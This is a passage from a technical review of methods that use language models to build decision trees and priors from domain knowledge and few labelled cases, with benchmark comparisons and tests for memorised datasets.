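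The private datasets cannot have that problem, and they show why prior knowledge can beat learning from a very small dataset. The knee dataset has 20 columns and 34 patients, of whom about 23 are left for training. The best data-driven tree used only height. GPT-4o's best tree used the thickness of the cartilage, a magnetic resonance measure of its deep layers, and whether doctors judged the knee mechanically stable. The target was abnormal change in the cartilage over a year, so GPT-4o's choices are the ones an orthopaedist would consider first. Height probably separated the patients by chance, like the odd file numbers among the ten patients in the first section. For pain after injury, Claude's best tree used worst pain and a questionnaire on confidence in coping with pain, while the best data-driven tree used the number of fractures and the extent of the pain.

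The knee data has only 34 patients, so each test set has about eleven, and one more or one fewer correct prediction changes the score noticeably. Only GPT-4o did better than the data-driven tree there. The pain result is more reliable, since all four models beat the data-driven tree and 82 patients had a known outcome. But TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, reached 0.76 on the pain data, well above every language model's median score.

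### Diabetes, weather and presidential approval

The step-by-step procedure also had uneven results. On a diabetes dataset, Carrasco and colleagues' trees had an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for a tree grown from labelled data. The accuracies were 0.50 compared with 0.91 on a weather dataset, and about 0.41 compared with 0.73 on presidential approval in 2024.

GPT-4o mini's trees did worse on weather and approval than on diabetes, but the model had most of the knowledge needed for those two subjects. When Carrasco and colleagues had it classify the cases directly, without building a tree, it scored 0.88 on weather and 0.66 on approval. Building the tree lost some of that knowledge, possibly because of the harmonic mean or because splitting stopped at a probability of 0.9 that the model itself had estimated. It may also be that no single threshold per column captures what the model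 uses when it sees all the values of a case together.

### Two retests from 2026

Qiu and colleagues ran both procedures on eight datasets with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. They used Knauer's published code for the single prompt. Carrasco's code was not public, so they rebuilt the step-by-step procedure from its description, and its scores may partly reflect differences from the original. For comparison, they grew CART trees from two labelled cases per class. The table gives accuracy.

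| Dataset | Single prompt | Step by step | CART, two cases per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.946 | 0.547 | 0.882 |
| Diabetes | 0.729 | 0.641 | 0.546 |
| Spam | 0.645 | 0.732 | 0.723 |
| Blood donation | 0.597 | 0.371 | 0.565 |
| Breast cancer | 0.554 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Abalone age | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.689 |
| Glioma (brain tumour) grade | 0.504 | 0.743 | 0.592 |
| Nursery school applications | 0.485 | 0.450 | 0.602 |
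| Average | 0.626 | 0.564 | 0.637 |

The 0.946 on Iris should be excluded because the single prompt contains a finished Iris tree as its example. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.58 for the single prompt, 0.57 for the step-by-step procedure and 0.60 for CART. The two zero-shot procedures are about equally good, and on average they perform slightly worse than CART trained on two labelled cases per class.

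Results varied widely between datasets. On diabetes, the single-prompt tree beat a CART tree trained on 32 labelled cases, which reached only 0.686. On nursery applications, CART beat the single-prompt tree with six cases and reached 0.786 with twelve. A developer who can label a dozen cases should also grow a CART tree and compare the two, unless the subject is as well documented as diabetes.

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, tested Knauer's prompt with GPT-4o mini on 24 well-known datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. The trees averaged 0.594, while the same model scored 0.728 when it classified each row directly. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since a tree with four leaves can give cases at most four different scores. On eight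 datasets released after October 2024, too late to be in the model's training data, the trees averaged 0.58 and direct classification 0.66. Trees did better on two of the eight. The largest gap was in telling giant stars from dwarfs, where direct classification scored 0.995 and the trees 0.63.

Both retests used models from 2024, so they don't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 write trees. The one reasoning model in Knauer's test, o1-preview, had the smallest deficit, which suggests that stronger models would do better. But some of the failures come from what the prompt leaves out, and stronger models would still receive the same prompt.

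### What the prompt leaves out

Zero-shot trees work best when textbooks give numerical rules relating the columns to the target. Medical texts give the glucose level and body mass index above which diabetes becomes likely, and a model can use these as thresholds. No text gives the rule one school system used to rank its nursery applications. The blood donation dataset records whether donors in a Taiwanese city gave blood in March 2007. A model can guess that frequent donors are more likely to return, but it can hardly guess how often someone must have donated for a return to be likely. Presidential approval in 2024 is similarly difficult to predict, because the thresholds depend on the opinions of one population at one time.

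The model also needs the units of each column. It might split cholesterol at about 5.2, a threshold in millimoles per litre. If the table is in milligrams per decilitre, where normal values are near 200, every patient falls on the "high" side and the split does not separate them. It needs the meaning of category codes too. A "chest pain" column with values 1 to 4 is useless if the model has no information about which number stands for which kind of pain.

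A model that classifies rows directly has an advantage over one that must write the whole tree before seeing any values. A cholesterol of 212, for example, shows which unit the data uses. This could explain much of the gap in accuracy between the two methods when they use the same model. On the glioma data, Qwen2.5 classified 85.5% of cases correctly row by row, while its single-prompt tree got 50.4%.

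Another explanation, from Qiu and colleagues, is that language models write separate conditions better than whole paths from the root to a leaf. They had Qwen2.5 generate both, with four conditions in total each time. The separate conditions scored 51% and the paths 39%, on a measure that gives zero for any case that no rule covers. A path with several conditions covers fewer cases than a single condition does, so the measure accounts for some of the difference.

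More context in the prompt seems to help. When Knauer and colleagues added a description of the dataset and its columns to the bankruptcy prompt, F1 rose by 0.18 for o1-preview, 0.13 for Gemini, 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Claude. Bankruptcy was the only dataset on which they tried this. Still, a developer who knows the units, the codes and roughly how common each class is can add this information with little effort.

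### Scores far below chance

Claude's tree for predicting a politician's party from 16 congressional votes had an F1 of 0.11 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right within each party) of 0.10. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, so the tree must have used votes that separate the parties very well but attached the party names the wrong way round. Swapping the two labels would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.90, slightly above o1-preview's 0.88.

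Several mistakes could produce this. If the classes were coded as 0 and 1, the model, or the code it wrote, may have assumed the wrong order. If the votes were coded as numbers, the model may have taken "no" for "yes". Or the model may have been wrong about which party supported a bill. The score doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Repeating the request did not help either, because Knauer and colleagues had set the randomness of the replies to zero, and a model at that setting tends to make the same mistake each time.

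The low scores on heart disease have a different cause. GPT-4o and o1-preview both had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is what a tree gets by putting every patient in the same class. If that class contains a share s of the patients, its F1 is 2s / (1 + s) and the other class's F1 is zero, so the average is s / (1 + s). GPT-4o's average F1 of 0.39 corresponds to a share of 64%, and o1-preview's 0.27 to a share of 37%. These shares add up to almost exactly one, so GPT-4o's trees probably put everyone in the larger class and o1-preview's put everyone in the smaller one. A threshold in the wrong unit or a misread code would have that effect.

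The accuracy of 0.371 on blood donation in Qiu's test could also come from overestimating how many donors return. About 24% of the donors in that dataset gave blood again, so a tree that predicted most would return could be wrong about most of them, even if it used sensible columns.

Averages can conceal these errors. Grushina and colleagues replaced every ROC-AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value, on the standard argument that a consistently wrong classifier becomes a good one when its answers are reversed. This fairly measures the information in a ranking, but someone who receives a zero-shot tree does not know that its predictions are reversed and will act on them. The 0.594 may therefore overstate the trees' performance. Five labelled cases would almost certainly reveal a tree that is wrong nine times in ten, so it makes little sense to use a zero-shot tree without collecting at least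 that many.

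## Building a tree from a model's knowledge and a few labelled cases

A few labelled cases can help to build a better tree as well as expose a bad zero-shot one. Several recent methods have the language model propose rules that are plausible given what the columns mean, then use the labelled cases to choose among those rules or correct them. In the first section's example, an odd file number scored as well as temperature by chance, but a language model is unlikely to propose a rule about file numbers.

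### Rules from the model, counts from the data

Qiu and colleagues, who retested the two zero-shot procedures, built a method of their own called LLMT. It has three stages.

1. The model receives the names, types and descriptions of the columns and the classes, but no rows. It outputs ten rules for a tree of depth three, or fifteen for depth four. Each rule is a single test such as "glucose < 140", with a confidence score of up to 10.
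2. Code builds the tree from the top. At each node it takes the unused rules with the highest confidence, calculates the weighted Gini of each one on the labelled cases there, and uses the best. If none of them lowers the impurity, it tries the rules with the next highest confidence.
3. For each leaf, the model receives the tests on the path to it and estimates a probability for each class. If one class gets more than 0.7 and differs from the leaf's current label, the leaf takes the model's label.

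Qiu and colleagues work through an example with four people, two of whom have diabetes. The model proposes testing for glucose below 140 (confidence 10), body mass index below 30 (9), age below 30 (8) and a family-history score below 0.5 (8). The code nevertheless puts body mass index at the root, presumably because all four people had glucose readings under 140 and that test could not separate them. Body mass index separates one healthy person from the other three people, which lowers the weighted Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.33. The next test is family history.

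Using code to count labelled cases removes several faults of the zero-shot trees. With even a few labelled cases, the code can use CART's weighted Gini instead of the harmonic mean. A threshold in the wrong unit doesn't reduce impurity, so the code doesn't choose it. If the model has matched the party names to the wrong votes, the code corrects them using the labelled cases in each leaf.

The third stage weakens that last protection, because a confident model can replace a correct label derived from the cases. It still improved results in the tests, by 8% on diabetes and 2% on spam, probably because one or two cases are too few to label a leaf reliably. A developer worried about reversed labels could let the model change only the leaves with that few cases.

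With two labelled cases per class, LLMT had an average accuracy of 0.753 over the eight datasets of the zero-shot retest. TabPFN, the network pretrained on synthetic tables, averaged 0.748, so LLMT's advantage over it is that a person can read its tree. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, averaged 0.676, and CART averaged 0.637. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, averaged 0.587. It adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. All methods that call a language model used Qwen2.5-72B.

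On nursery applications, the method scored 0.762 with one labelled case per class, while the same model's single-prompt tree scored 0.485. Three cases give little information for choosing among rules, so most of the gain must come from having the model write separate rules and label the leaves instead of composing a whole tree.

Qiu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the short list of rules. If a procedure can build at most N different trees, then with probability 1 − δ the finished tree's true error rate exceeds its error rate on n labelled cases by no more than

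√( 2 (log N + log(2/δ)) / n ).

A tree of depth three has seven tests, which can be chosen from ten rules in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 604,800 ways. For 32 cases and δ = 0.05 the bound is 1.03, which guarantees nothing, since no error rate exceeds 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 3,400 cases. Qiu and colleagues admit that the bound is loose with so few cases and use it mainly as a reason to keep trees shallow, because the number of possible trees, N, grows very fast with depth.

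The finished tree is as readable as a zero-shot one, and it runs without the model. Patient records stay in the clinic while the tree is built, because the model receives only column names and rules. Some trees are tiny, and the example for diabetes only tests whether glucose is below 125. LLMT's accuracy on diabetes was 0.770 in all ten runs at each of 8, 16 and 32 cases, so it probably found that same test each time. For tables with more than a hundred columns, Qiu and colleagues instead let 5 to 30 such trees vote. This was more accurate than XGBoost on all three datasets they tried, but 30 trees are too many to apply by hand.

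### What goes wrong when the model receives the rows

GPTree, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows the model batches of labelled training rows and has it derive candidate rules from them. In Qiu and colleagues' reproduction, its accuracy sometimes fell as the number of labelled cases grew. On diabetes it fell from 0.646 with 8 cases to 0.594 with 32, and on nursery applications from 0.780 with 12 cases to 0.720 with 48. CART improved over both ranges.

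The simplest design is to give the language model the labelled rows and ask it for a complete tree. With 48 cases from the Nursery dataset, the resulting trees had an accuracy of 0.516. CART reached 0.801 with the same number of cases, and LLMT reached 0.840 with the same language model.

One likely reason is that many patterns in a few rows are coincidences. If the only two ill patients in the prompt are both left-handed farmers, the model may write a rule about farmers. A wrong label does similar damage, because it is a quarter of the evidence when there are only four rows. In LLMT, a wrong label can change which of two sensible rules is chosen, but it can't add a senseless rule to the candidates.

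The other difficulty is counting. Choosing a threshold from 48 rows requires counting the cases of each class on either side of every possible value. A language model that writes a threshold straight into its reply has not done this count, and a reader cannot see the mistake from the reply. Code counts exactly every time. The experiments do not separate the two causes, but a 2026 model that can run its own code would avoid much of the counting problem.

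DeLTa, a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues, gives the language model rules learned from the labelled cases instead of the cases themselves. It trains a random forest on the cases, has the language model rewrite the forest's rules, and uses the new rules to guide another model that corrects the forest's errors. With few cases the forest is poor, and rewriting its rules does not make up for this. DeLTa averaged 0.617 with two cases per class, slightly below CART. The final predictor, a forest plus a correction, is much harder to read than a tree.

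### Choosing splits with the help of unlabelled rows

Labels are often scarce even when there is plenty of data. A clinic may have thousands of records but confirmed diagnoses for only twenty. CART can't use the unlabelled records, because Gini impurity depends only on labels. *FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the unlabelled records to inform the language model, which was GPT-4o in the main tests.

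1. At each node, code writes a prompt with the task, the labelled rows that have reached the node, and a summary of every column over all rows there, labelled or not. The summary gives statistics for numerical columns and frequencies for categories.
2. The model reasons about which columns influence the target, then outputs one column and a threshold, or a list of categories. Code splits the rows accordingly and moves on to the next node.
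3. At each leaf, the model receives the path as a written rule, together with the labelled rows that ended there, and outputs the leaf's prediction once. The tree stores it.
4. The procedure repeats on random resamples of the rows, with nine tenths of the columns available, until there are between three and ten trees. They vote on classes or average their numbers.

The summary gives the model the scale of each column, which is missing from a zero-shot prompt. In a dataset on computer load, the model split free swap space at 500,000, a figure it is unlikely to have guessed from the column's name. When Yang and colleagues removed the unlabelled rows, the forests did worse however many labels they had.

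ForestLLM's formula picks the split with the highest product of "causal plausibility" and "evidential support", and no part of the method calculates Gini impurity. However, the published prompt instructs the model to return only a condition and the reasoning behind it, so a developer has no scores to check. The design also sends labelled rows to the model's operator.

A finished forest runs without the language model, and each tree is readable, but a person applying the forest by hand would have to work through up to ten trees and count the votes.

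### Where ordinary methods catch up

Yang and colleagues tested ForestLLM on 13 classification and 10 regression datasets, with 4 to 48 labelled rows in total and ten random splits of each dataset. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the classification datasets.

| Labelled rows | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForestLLM | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| TabPFN | 0.656 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.772 | 0.796 |
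| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.766 |
| XGBoost | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| CART | 0.576 | 0.620 | 0.650 | 0.682 | 0.701 |

With four labelled rows, ForestLLM is far ahead of TabPFN. Increasing the number to 48 adds only 0.012 to ForestLLM's score but 0.140 to TabPFN's, and the two are then level, as they are on the regression datasets. Almost all of ForestLLM's score therefore comes from the language model's prior and the unlabelled rows, which may be why receiving raw rows did it no visible harm.

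An ordinary random forest overtook ForestLLM earlier than the average suggests on the dataset GPT-4o is least likely to have memorised, a set of 320 patients examined for gallstones that appeared after the model's training data ended. ForestLLM scored 0.658 with 4 labelled rows and 0.663 with 48. The random forest narrowly passed it at 32 rows and reached 0.725 at 48, while TabPFN reached 0.793. The model's prior knowledge was as useful as roughly thirty labelled patients on this dataset. On some older datasets it was as useful as more than 48 labelled rows, but part of that may be recall of published data.

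LLMT's accuracy against ordinary methods shows a similar pattern.

| Dataset | Labelled cases | LLMT | CART | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery school applications | 6 | 0.762 | 0.602 | 0.434 | 0.558 |
| | 12 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.744 | 0.670 |
| | 48 | 0.840 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.855 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 0.764 | 0.546 | 0.690 | 0.618 |
| | 32 | 0.770 | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.748 |
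| Spam | 4 | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.600 | 0.790 |
| | 32 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.835 |

On nursery applications, CART matched LLMT at 12 labelled cases, and logistic regression was ahead at 48. On diabetes and spam, no method in the table beat LLMT with up to 32 labelled cases. The test sets had only 100 cases, so logistic regression trailed at 32 by about two patients on diabetes and one email on spam.

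LLMT's nursery scores also depend on the depth limit. With 24 cases it scored 0.740 at depth two, 0.818 at depth three and 0.713 at depth four. Of these, only the depth-three score is higher than CART's 0.803. A developer with 24 labelled cases would have trouble choosing the right depth.

So the model's knowledge helps most when there are fewer than about a dozen labelled cases. The best ordinary method usually catches up somewhere between a dozen and fifty cases, or sooner if the subject is poorly documented. A single CART tree often needs more cases to catch up, which matters to someone who needs one readable tree.

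### An agent that edits the tree

Several hundred labelled rows are enough to test a model's ideas one at a time. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent, a language model (here GPT-5) that writes code, receives the output and decides what to run next.

1. The agent receives the training rows, a separate set of validation rows, a short description of the columns and the target, and a small code library for trees.
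2. It explores the data and usually fits an ordinary CART tree as a start. The library prints the tree with a number for each node.
3. It forms a hypothesis and edits the tree. It can cut off a branch, change a threshold, create a new column, or replace a branch with one that it writes itself or fits to the rows that reach that point.
4. It scores the edited tree on the validation rows and decides whether to keep the change. The cycle runs up to 20 times, takes at most ten minutes and costs at most 30 cents.

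In a run on gym-class bookings, for example, the agent tried to split the two largest leaves. It then added columns for weekend classes, early bookings and strenuous classes, and refitted the tree.

The test covered 17 datasets of 748 to 2,400 rows. The agent's tree beat a tuned CART tree on 16 of them, but mostly by small margins. On 9 of the 17, it beat a version of DeLTa that uses CART for its corrections. On the eight datasets with two classes, the average ROC-AUC was 0.793 for the agent's tree, 0.778 for CART, 0.839 for XGBoost and 0.844 for TabPFN. Over all 17 datasets, the agent's tree beat XGBoost on two and TabPFN on one, so with this much data the reason to choose a single tree is that people can read it.

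The agent's trees are easier to read than CART's, averaging about 21 leaves against about 80 for tuned CART. Some of their tests use columns that the agent invented, so the clinic or gym needs a few lines of code to calculate them, but it doesn't need the language model.

Most of the gain came from letting the model run code. When Yakushev and colleagues had it write its best tree in one reply instead, ROC-AUC on the gym data fell from 0.818 to 0.692. The columns the agent invented also contributed. A tuned CART tree that used them reached 0.802 on the gym data and did at least as well as the agent's own tree on 5 of the 17 datasets. Removing the dataset description had small and inconsistent effects. This fits the crossing points above, since with hundreds of rows the data already contain most of what the model could add.

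The loop can overfit when the table is small, because the agent judges every edit on the same validation rows. After twenty attempts, some edits will look good by luck. With a fifth of 48 labelled cases set aside, the agent would judge each edit on about ten cases, and one unusual patient could change the decision. Yakushev and colleagues did not measure how much their agent overfits.

A model's prior knowledge still matters with hundreds of labelled rows if the data lack a relevant column. Yakushev and colleagues deleted glucose from the diabetes training data and told the agent only that the column was missing, would be available later and was very important. The agent used general knowledge to add a glucose test to its tree. The tree did about as well as one built with the glucose data, and better than trees built without any mention of glucose. Similarly, a clinic that starts a new blood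 test can't check the model's threshold against its old records, so it depends entirely on the model until it has labelled cases with the new measurement.

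## Finding out what the skill rests on: meaningful names, recall or inference from examples

A language model can do well on a tuning task or a small table for three reasons. It may use general knowledge that the names in the prompt bring in, for example that high glucose goes with diabetes. It may have memorised the dataset or published results about it. Or it may infer the pattern from the examples in the prompt, as a Gaussian process does. All three produce the same good score on a public benchmark, but the results will differ when a clinic uses the model on its own patients. General knowledge still helps there if the columns measure familiar things. Memorised rows are useless, because nobody has published the clinic's data. Inference from examples works on any subject, but only after the clinic has collected enough examples.

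Researchers tell these explanations apart by removing one source of help and measuring the score again. Masking the names keeps the model from applying general knowledge about them, and new or altered data keep it from relying on recall. Newly invented functions without names leave only inference from examples. A zero-shot tree is built without examples, so its accuracy must come from names or recall.

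### Masking the names

In a name-masking test, the language model does the same task twice, once with the normal prompt and once with symbols replacing the meaningful names and the numbers unchanged. A drop in its score measures how much the names contribute. A GP or SMAC would give identical results both times because these methods never receive names.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on two components of LLAMBO. They deleted the model card and the data card from the prompt and renamed the settings X1, X2 and so on, so that "max_depth is 8, min_samples_split is 0.1" became "X1 is 8, X2 is 0.1". GPT-3.5 received between 5 and 30 past trials and predicted the scores of 20 others. Masking made its predictions less accurate and its uncertainty less well calibrated, and the candidate sampler proposed worse settings.

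LLAMBO therefore depends on the text around the numbers, but the test removed the names and descriptions together, so it doesn't separate their effects. It may also understate their combined effect, because the numbers can reveal what the settings are. Whole numbers from 1 to 15 next to fractions below 1 still look like the settings of a random forest. But some of the drop may have occurred because a prompt full of symbols is unusual text.

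In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) rescaled the numbers as well as removing the names, which stopped information leaking through the original values. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty labelled rows and one row to classify, and presented each table in four formats. Here is the first flower in the Iris dataset in each format.

| Format | The first flower | What the prompt still reveals |
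|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length 5.1, sepal_width 3.5, petal_length 1.4, petal_width 0.2 | The dataset's name, the column names and the published values |
| Perturbed | sepal_length 5.2, sepal_width 3.4, petal_length 1.3, petal_width 0.2 | The dataset's name and the column names, with slightly changed digits |
| Task | Length of Sepal (cm) 5.21, Width of Sepal (cm) 3.43, Length of Petal (cm) 1.30, Width of Petal (cm) 0.19 | The meaning of the columns, in new wording |
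| Statistical | X1 2.65, X2 −2.76, X3 4.69, X4 4.33 | Only a pattern in the numbers |

Lower accuracy in the perturbed or task format than in the original suggests that the model was recalling the data, because the changes barely affect the classification problem. Lower accuracy in the statistical format than in the task format suggests that the model was using the names to draw on what it already knew.

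In the statistical format, both models still classified better than chance, but they did worse as the number of columns grew and needed more examples than standard learning algorithms. Additional examples helped GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5. Bordt and colleagues conclude that much of the models' performance on new datasets comes from general knowledge about the world.

The masking test is hardly worth running on zero-shot trees, since a list of meaningless symbols contains no information about the patients. For this reason, Knauer and colleagues left out public datasets with column names such as "xs" and "ys".

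### Getting the model to state its prior

Name masking measures how much the names matter, but not what expectations the model derives from them. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Expert Prior Elicitation in Predictive Modelling*, had GPT-3.5 write its expectations as numbers. They used linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the columns.

1. A person writes a description of the task, and a language model rephrases it to give 100 versions.
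2. For each version, GPT-3.5 outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the weight of every column. For urinary infections, a positive mean for bathroom visits implies that more visits make an infection more likely.
3. Code mixes the 100 bell curves for each weight into a single prior.
4. Ordinary Bayesian inference combines this prior with the labelled cases.

The researchers compared the result with a neutral prior, in which every weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

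| Dataset | Effect of GPT-3.5's prior |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection (private) | More accurate at every number of labels tested; the same accuracy with 55% fewer labels |
| California house prices | Lower error at every number of labels tested |
| Breast cancer | Clearly more accurate up to 40 labels |
| Heart disease | No noticeable difference |
| Wine quality | Less accurate beyond 25 labels |

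The infection data are the best evidence that names carry useful knowledge. They come from a dementia study and were never put online, so GPT-3.5 cannot have memorised them. Capstick and colleagues also added three facts from clinical practice to the description, for example that patients with an infection wake more often at night. Accuracy rose only slightly, because GPT-3.5's prior already had the right direction for all three.

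On heart disease, many of the bell curves that GPT-3.5 supplied had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the neutral prior. Capstick and colleagues find this reassuring, since a model with little useful knowledge can return the neutral prior. A zero-shot tree can't show a lack of knowledge in this way, because every leaf needs a class.

The wine result shows how a prior can do harm. Suppose the model gives a weight a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the labelled cases alone give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.3. Bayes' rule gives a combined estimate of 0.9, so the data have barely changed the model's estimate. A developer can limit this damage by widening the model's standard deviations before using them.

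GPT-3.5's stated prior also differed from the one behind its own predictions. To estimate the prior behind the predictions, Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 predict outcomes for made-up cases without labelled examples, then fitted a linear model to its answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference between the two priors ranged from 0.13 for wine to 0.39 for infections. The weights implied by the predictions often centred on zero, so GPT-3.5 seems to have used less knowledge when predicting than it could state when asked.

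The same technique can directly test whether a model's behaviour is approximately Bayesian. Capstick and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the implied prior and a set of labelled examples, then compared the result with the weights implied by GPT-3.5's predictions after seeing those examples. The difference was 0.02 for wine and 0.04 for heart disease, close to what Bayes' rule requires, but 0.32 for house prices. It was 0.01 for breast cancer, but a linear model described GPT-3.5's answers on that dataset too poorly for the figure to mean much. In their tests, a linear model given the stated prior consistently predicted better than GPT-3.5 did directly, and cost less.

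Researchers can also infer a model's prior from a chain of its predictions, without asking the model to state it. In an example from Zhu and Griffiths's *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, GPT-4 receives the age of a man, 20, and predicts that he will live to 65. Code then draws a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and GPT-4 predicts that a man of that age will live to 78. The next age is drawn from between 1 and 78, and so on for twelve rounds in each of 100 chains. If every prediction is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the predictions eventually follow the model's prior, whatever the starting age. The resulting priors resembled those that psychologists had measured in people, for quantities such as film takings and cake baking times. However, the convergence result assumes that in-context learning is Bayesian, so the resemblance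 is only indirect evidence that it is.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 2 write about 10,000 prediction tasks with one input. About 75% of the relationships were linear, mostly with positive slopes, and only 7% were quadratic. A straight line has its best value at one end of the range, whereas many hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, work best somewhere in the middle. An optimiser that expected mostly straight lines would need results or meaningful names to move it away from the ends. However, a model may have different expectations when it predicts results than when it invents tasks.

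### Testing for memorised tables

Tables circulate on the internet as plain text files, so a model can memorise them like any other text. Bordt and colleagues devised four tests for such memorisation and released them as a software package.

1. In the header test, the model receives the first rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones exactly.
2. In the row completion test, it receives several consecutive rows from a random place and has to reproduce the next one.
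3. In the feature completion test, it receives a row with one highly distinctive value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and has to fill it in.
4. In the first token test, it only has to produce the beginning of the next row. The researchers compare its success with that of always choosing the most common beginning.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model has memorised at least some of the table. If a missing value has three unpredictable digits, a guess is right one time in a thousand, so the chance of two or more correct guesses in 25 attempts is about three in ten thousand. A positive result still doesn't prove that the model has memorised the whole table.

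Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of all six datasets that were freely available before 2021. For Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris, the models could also supply rows or values from random places in the tables. For Adult and Housing, they reproduced only the opening rows, which often appear in published notebooks. The study found no evidence of memorisation on five datasets that were new or hard to obtain. Five open-weight models had mostly memorised the opening rows of the popular tables, and Iris was the only one they had memorised further. Researchers have tested LLAMBO and the tree-writing methods on some of these tables.

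Memorisation raised the scores. Changing digits and rewording columns lowered accuracy on the memorised datasets by 6 percentage points on average, but had no effect on unseen data. The effect of memorisation was much larger for share prices. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the NASDAQ index for twenty days and had it predict the next day's value. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which was in its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

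Knauer and colleagues used the same package on the 13 public datasets in their zero-shot tree experiments. At least one of their four models could reproduce the column names of 54% of the datasets, which they count as knowledge of the dataset. At least one had partly memorised the contents of 62%.

Their results do not clearly show that memorisation produced better trees. The median F1 score of o1-preview was 0.62 on the ten datasets with some evidence of knowledge or memorisation and 0.80 on the three without. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the medians were 0.54 and 0.73. But those three datasets were also easier, as trees fitted to data had a median of 0.99 on them and 0.74 on the other ten. Memorised rows may also help little in writing a tree, since the model would have to count classes across them to find a good threshold.

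A negative result on these tests proves little. The model may have memorised the table even though no prompt has extracted it, or it may have trained on the table without memorising it word for word. The tests also detect only memorised rows. A model that has memorised an article reporting the best depth of a random forest on Wine can tune that forest without any skill at optimisation, even though the article contains no rows. Leaving out the dataset's name doesn't prevent recognition either, because a data card that lists 150 rows, four numerical columns and three classes of equal size describes Iris.

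Data that cannot have been in the training text, such as the private and synthetic datasets in LLAMBO's tests, protect better against recall. Newly published data also work, but only for models trained before the data came out. The tables that were new to GPT-4 in 2024 have been online for years, so a test of a 2026 model needs newer ones.

### Why examples might lead to Bayesian inference

Inference from examples is the least obvious of the three explanations, since nobody trained these networks to fit a curve to a list of trials. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the ability comes from learning to predict coherent documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and to predict its next word, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues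 call this hidden feature a latent concept. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is an odd document, but its examples share a concept, and a model that infers it will answer "Polish".

Their proof rests on the following assumptions about the training text, the model and the prompt.

- Each training document begins with a random draw of a concept. A hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unobserved states, then generates the words, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
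- The language model has learned the resulting distribution of documents perfectly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in the training distribution.
- The marker between examples, such as a line break, is about equally likely under every concept.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text after such a marker would start in training.
- No event that matters has a probability of zero under the prompt's concept.

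The argument then has four steps.

1. The model's prediction is an average over concepts: p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt). The second factor is a Bayesian posterior.
2. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is its relative prior probability times exp(n × r). Here r is the average, over the examples, of the logarithm of how probable each example is under θ divided by how probable it is under the right concept.
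3. If r stays below zero for every wrong concept, their weights shrink exponentially. For example, if each example is half as probable under θ, then r is −0.69, and ten examples cut the weight of θ to about a thousandth of its starting value.
4. Only the right concept keeps its weight, so the prediction approaches the best possible one.

It is difficult to show that r stays below zero, because a prompt that strings together unrelated examples is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that r does stay below zero if, in each example, the evidence favouring the right concept exceeds the error caused by the unnatural joins, or Σ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim. KLⱼ measures how far the right and wrong concepts differ in their predictions of the j-th word, and the two ε terms bound the errors at the start of an example and at the marker. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet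 because they add more terms to the left side.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the latent concepts in the training data were crucial to in-context learning. Larger networks did better even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, which the theory does not explain. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one such result, where the error is at most log(N)/τ for a mixture of N component models and a prompt of length τ. Doubling the prompt length halves this bound, and adding component models raises it only slowly.

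Bayesian optimisation through prompts breaks several assumptions of the proof by Xie and colleagues. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, which no real model has. The relationship between a forest's settings and its error on a new dataset may not match any concept in the training text. The possible relationships also form a continuum, but the proof that the prediction becomes optimal requires clearly distinct concepts. For continuous families, Xie and colleagues show only that the error falls as examples get longer. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of independent examples, whereas an optimiser has about thirty and chooses each trial based on earlier ones.

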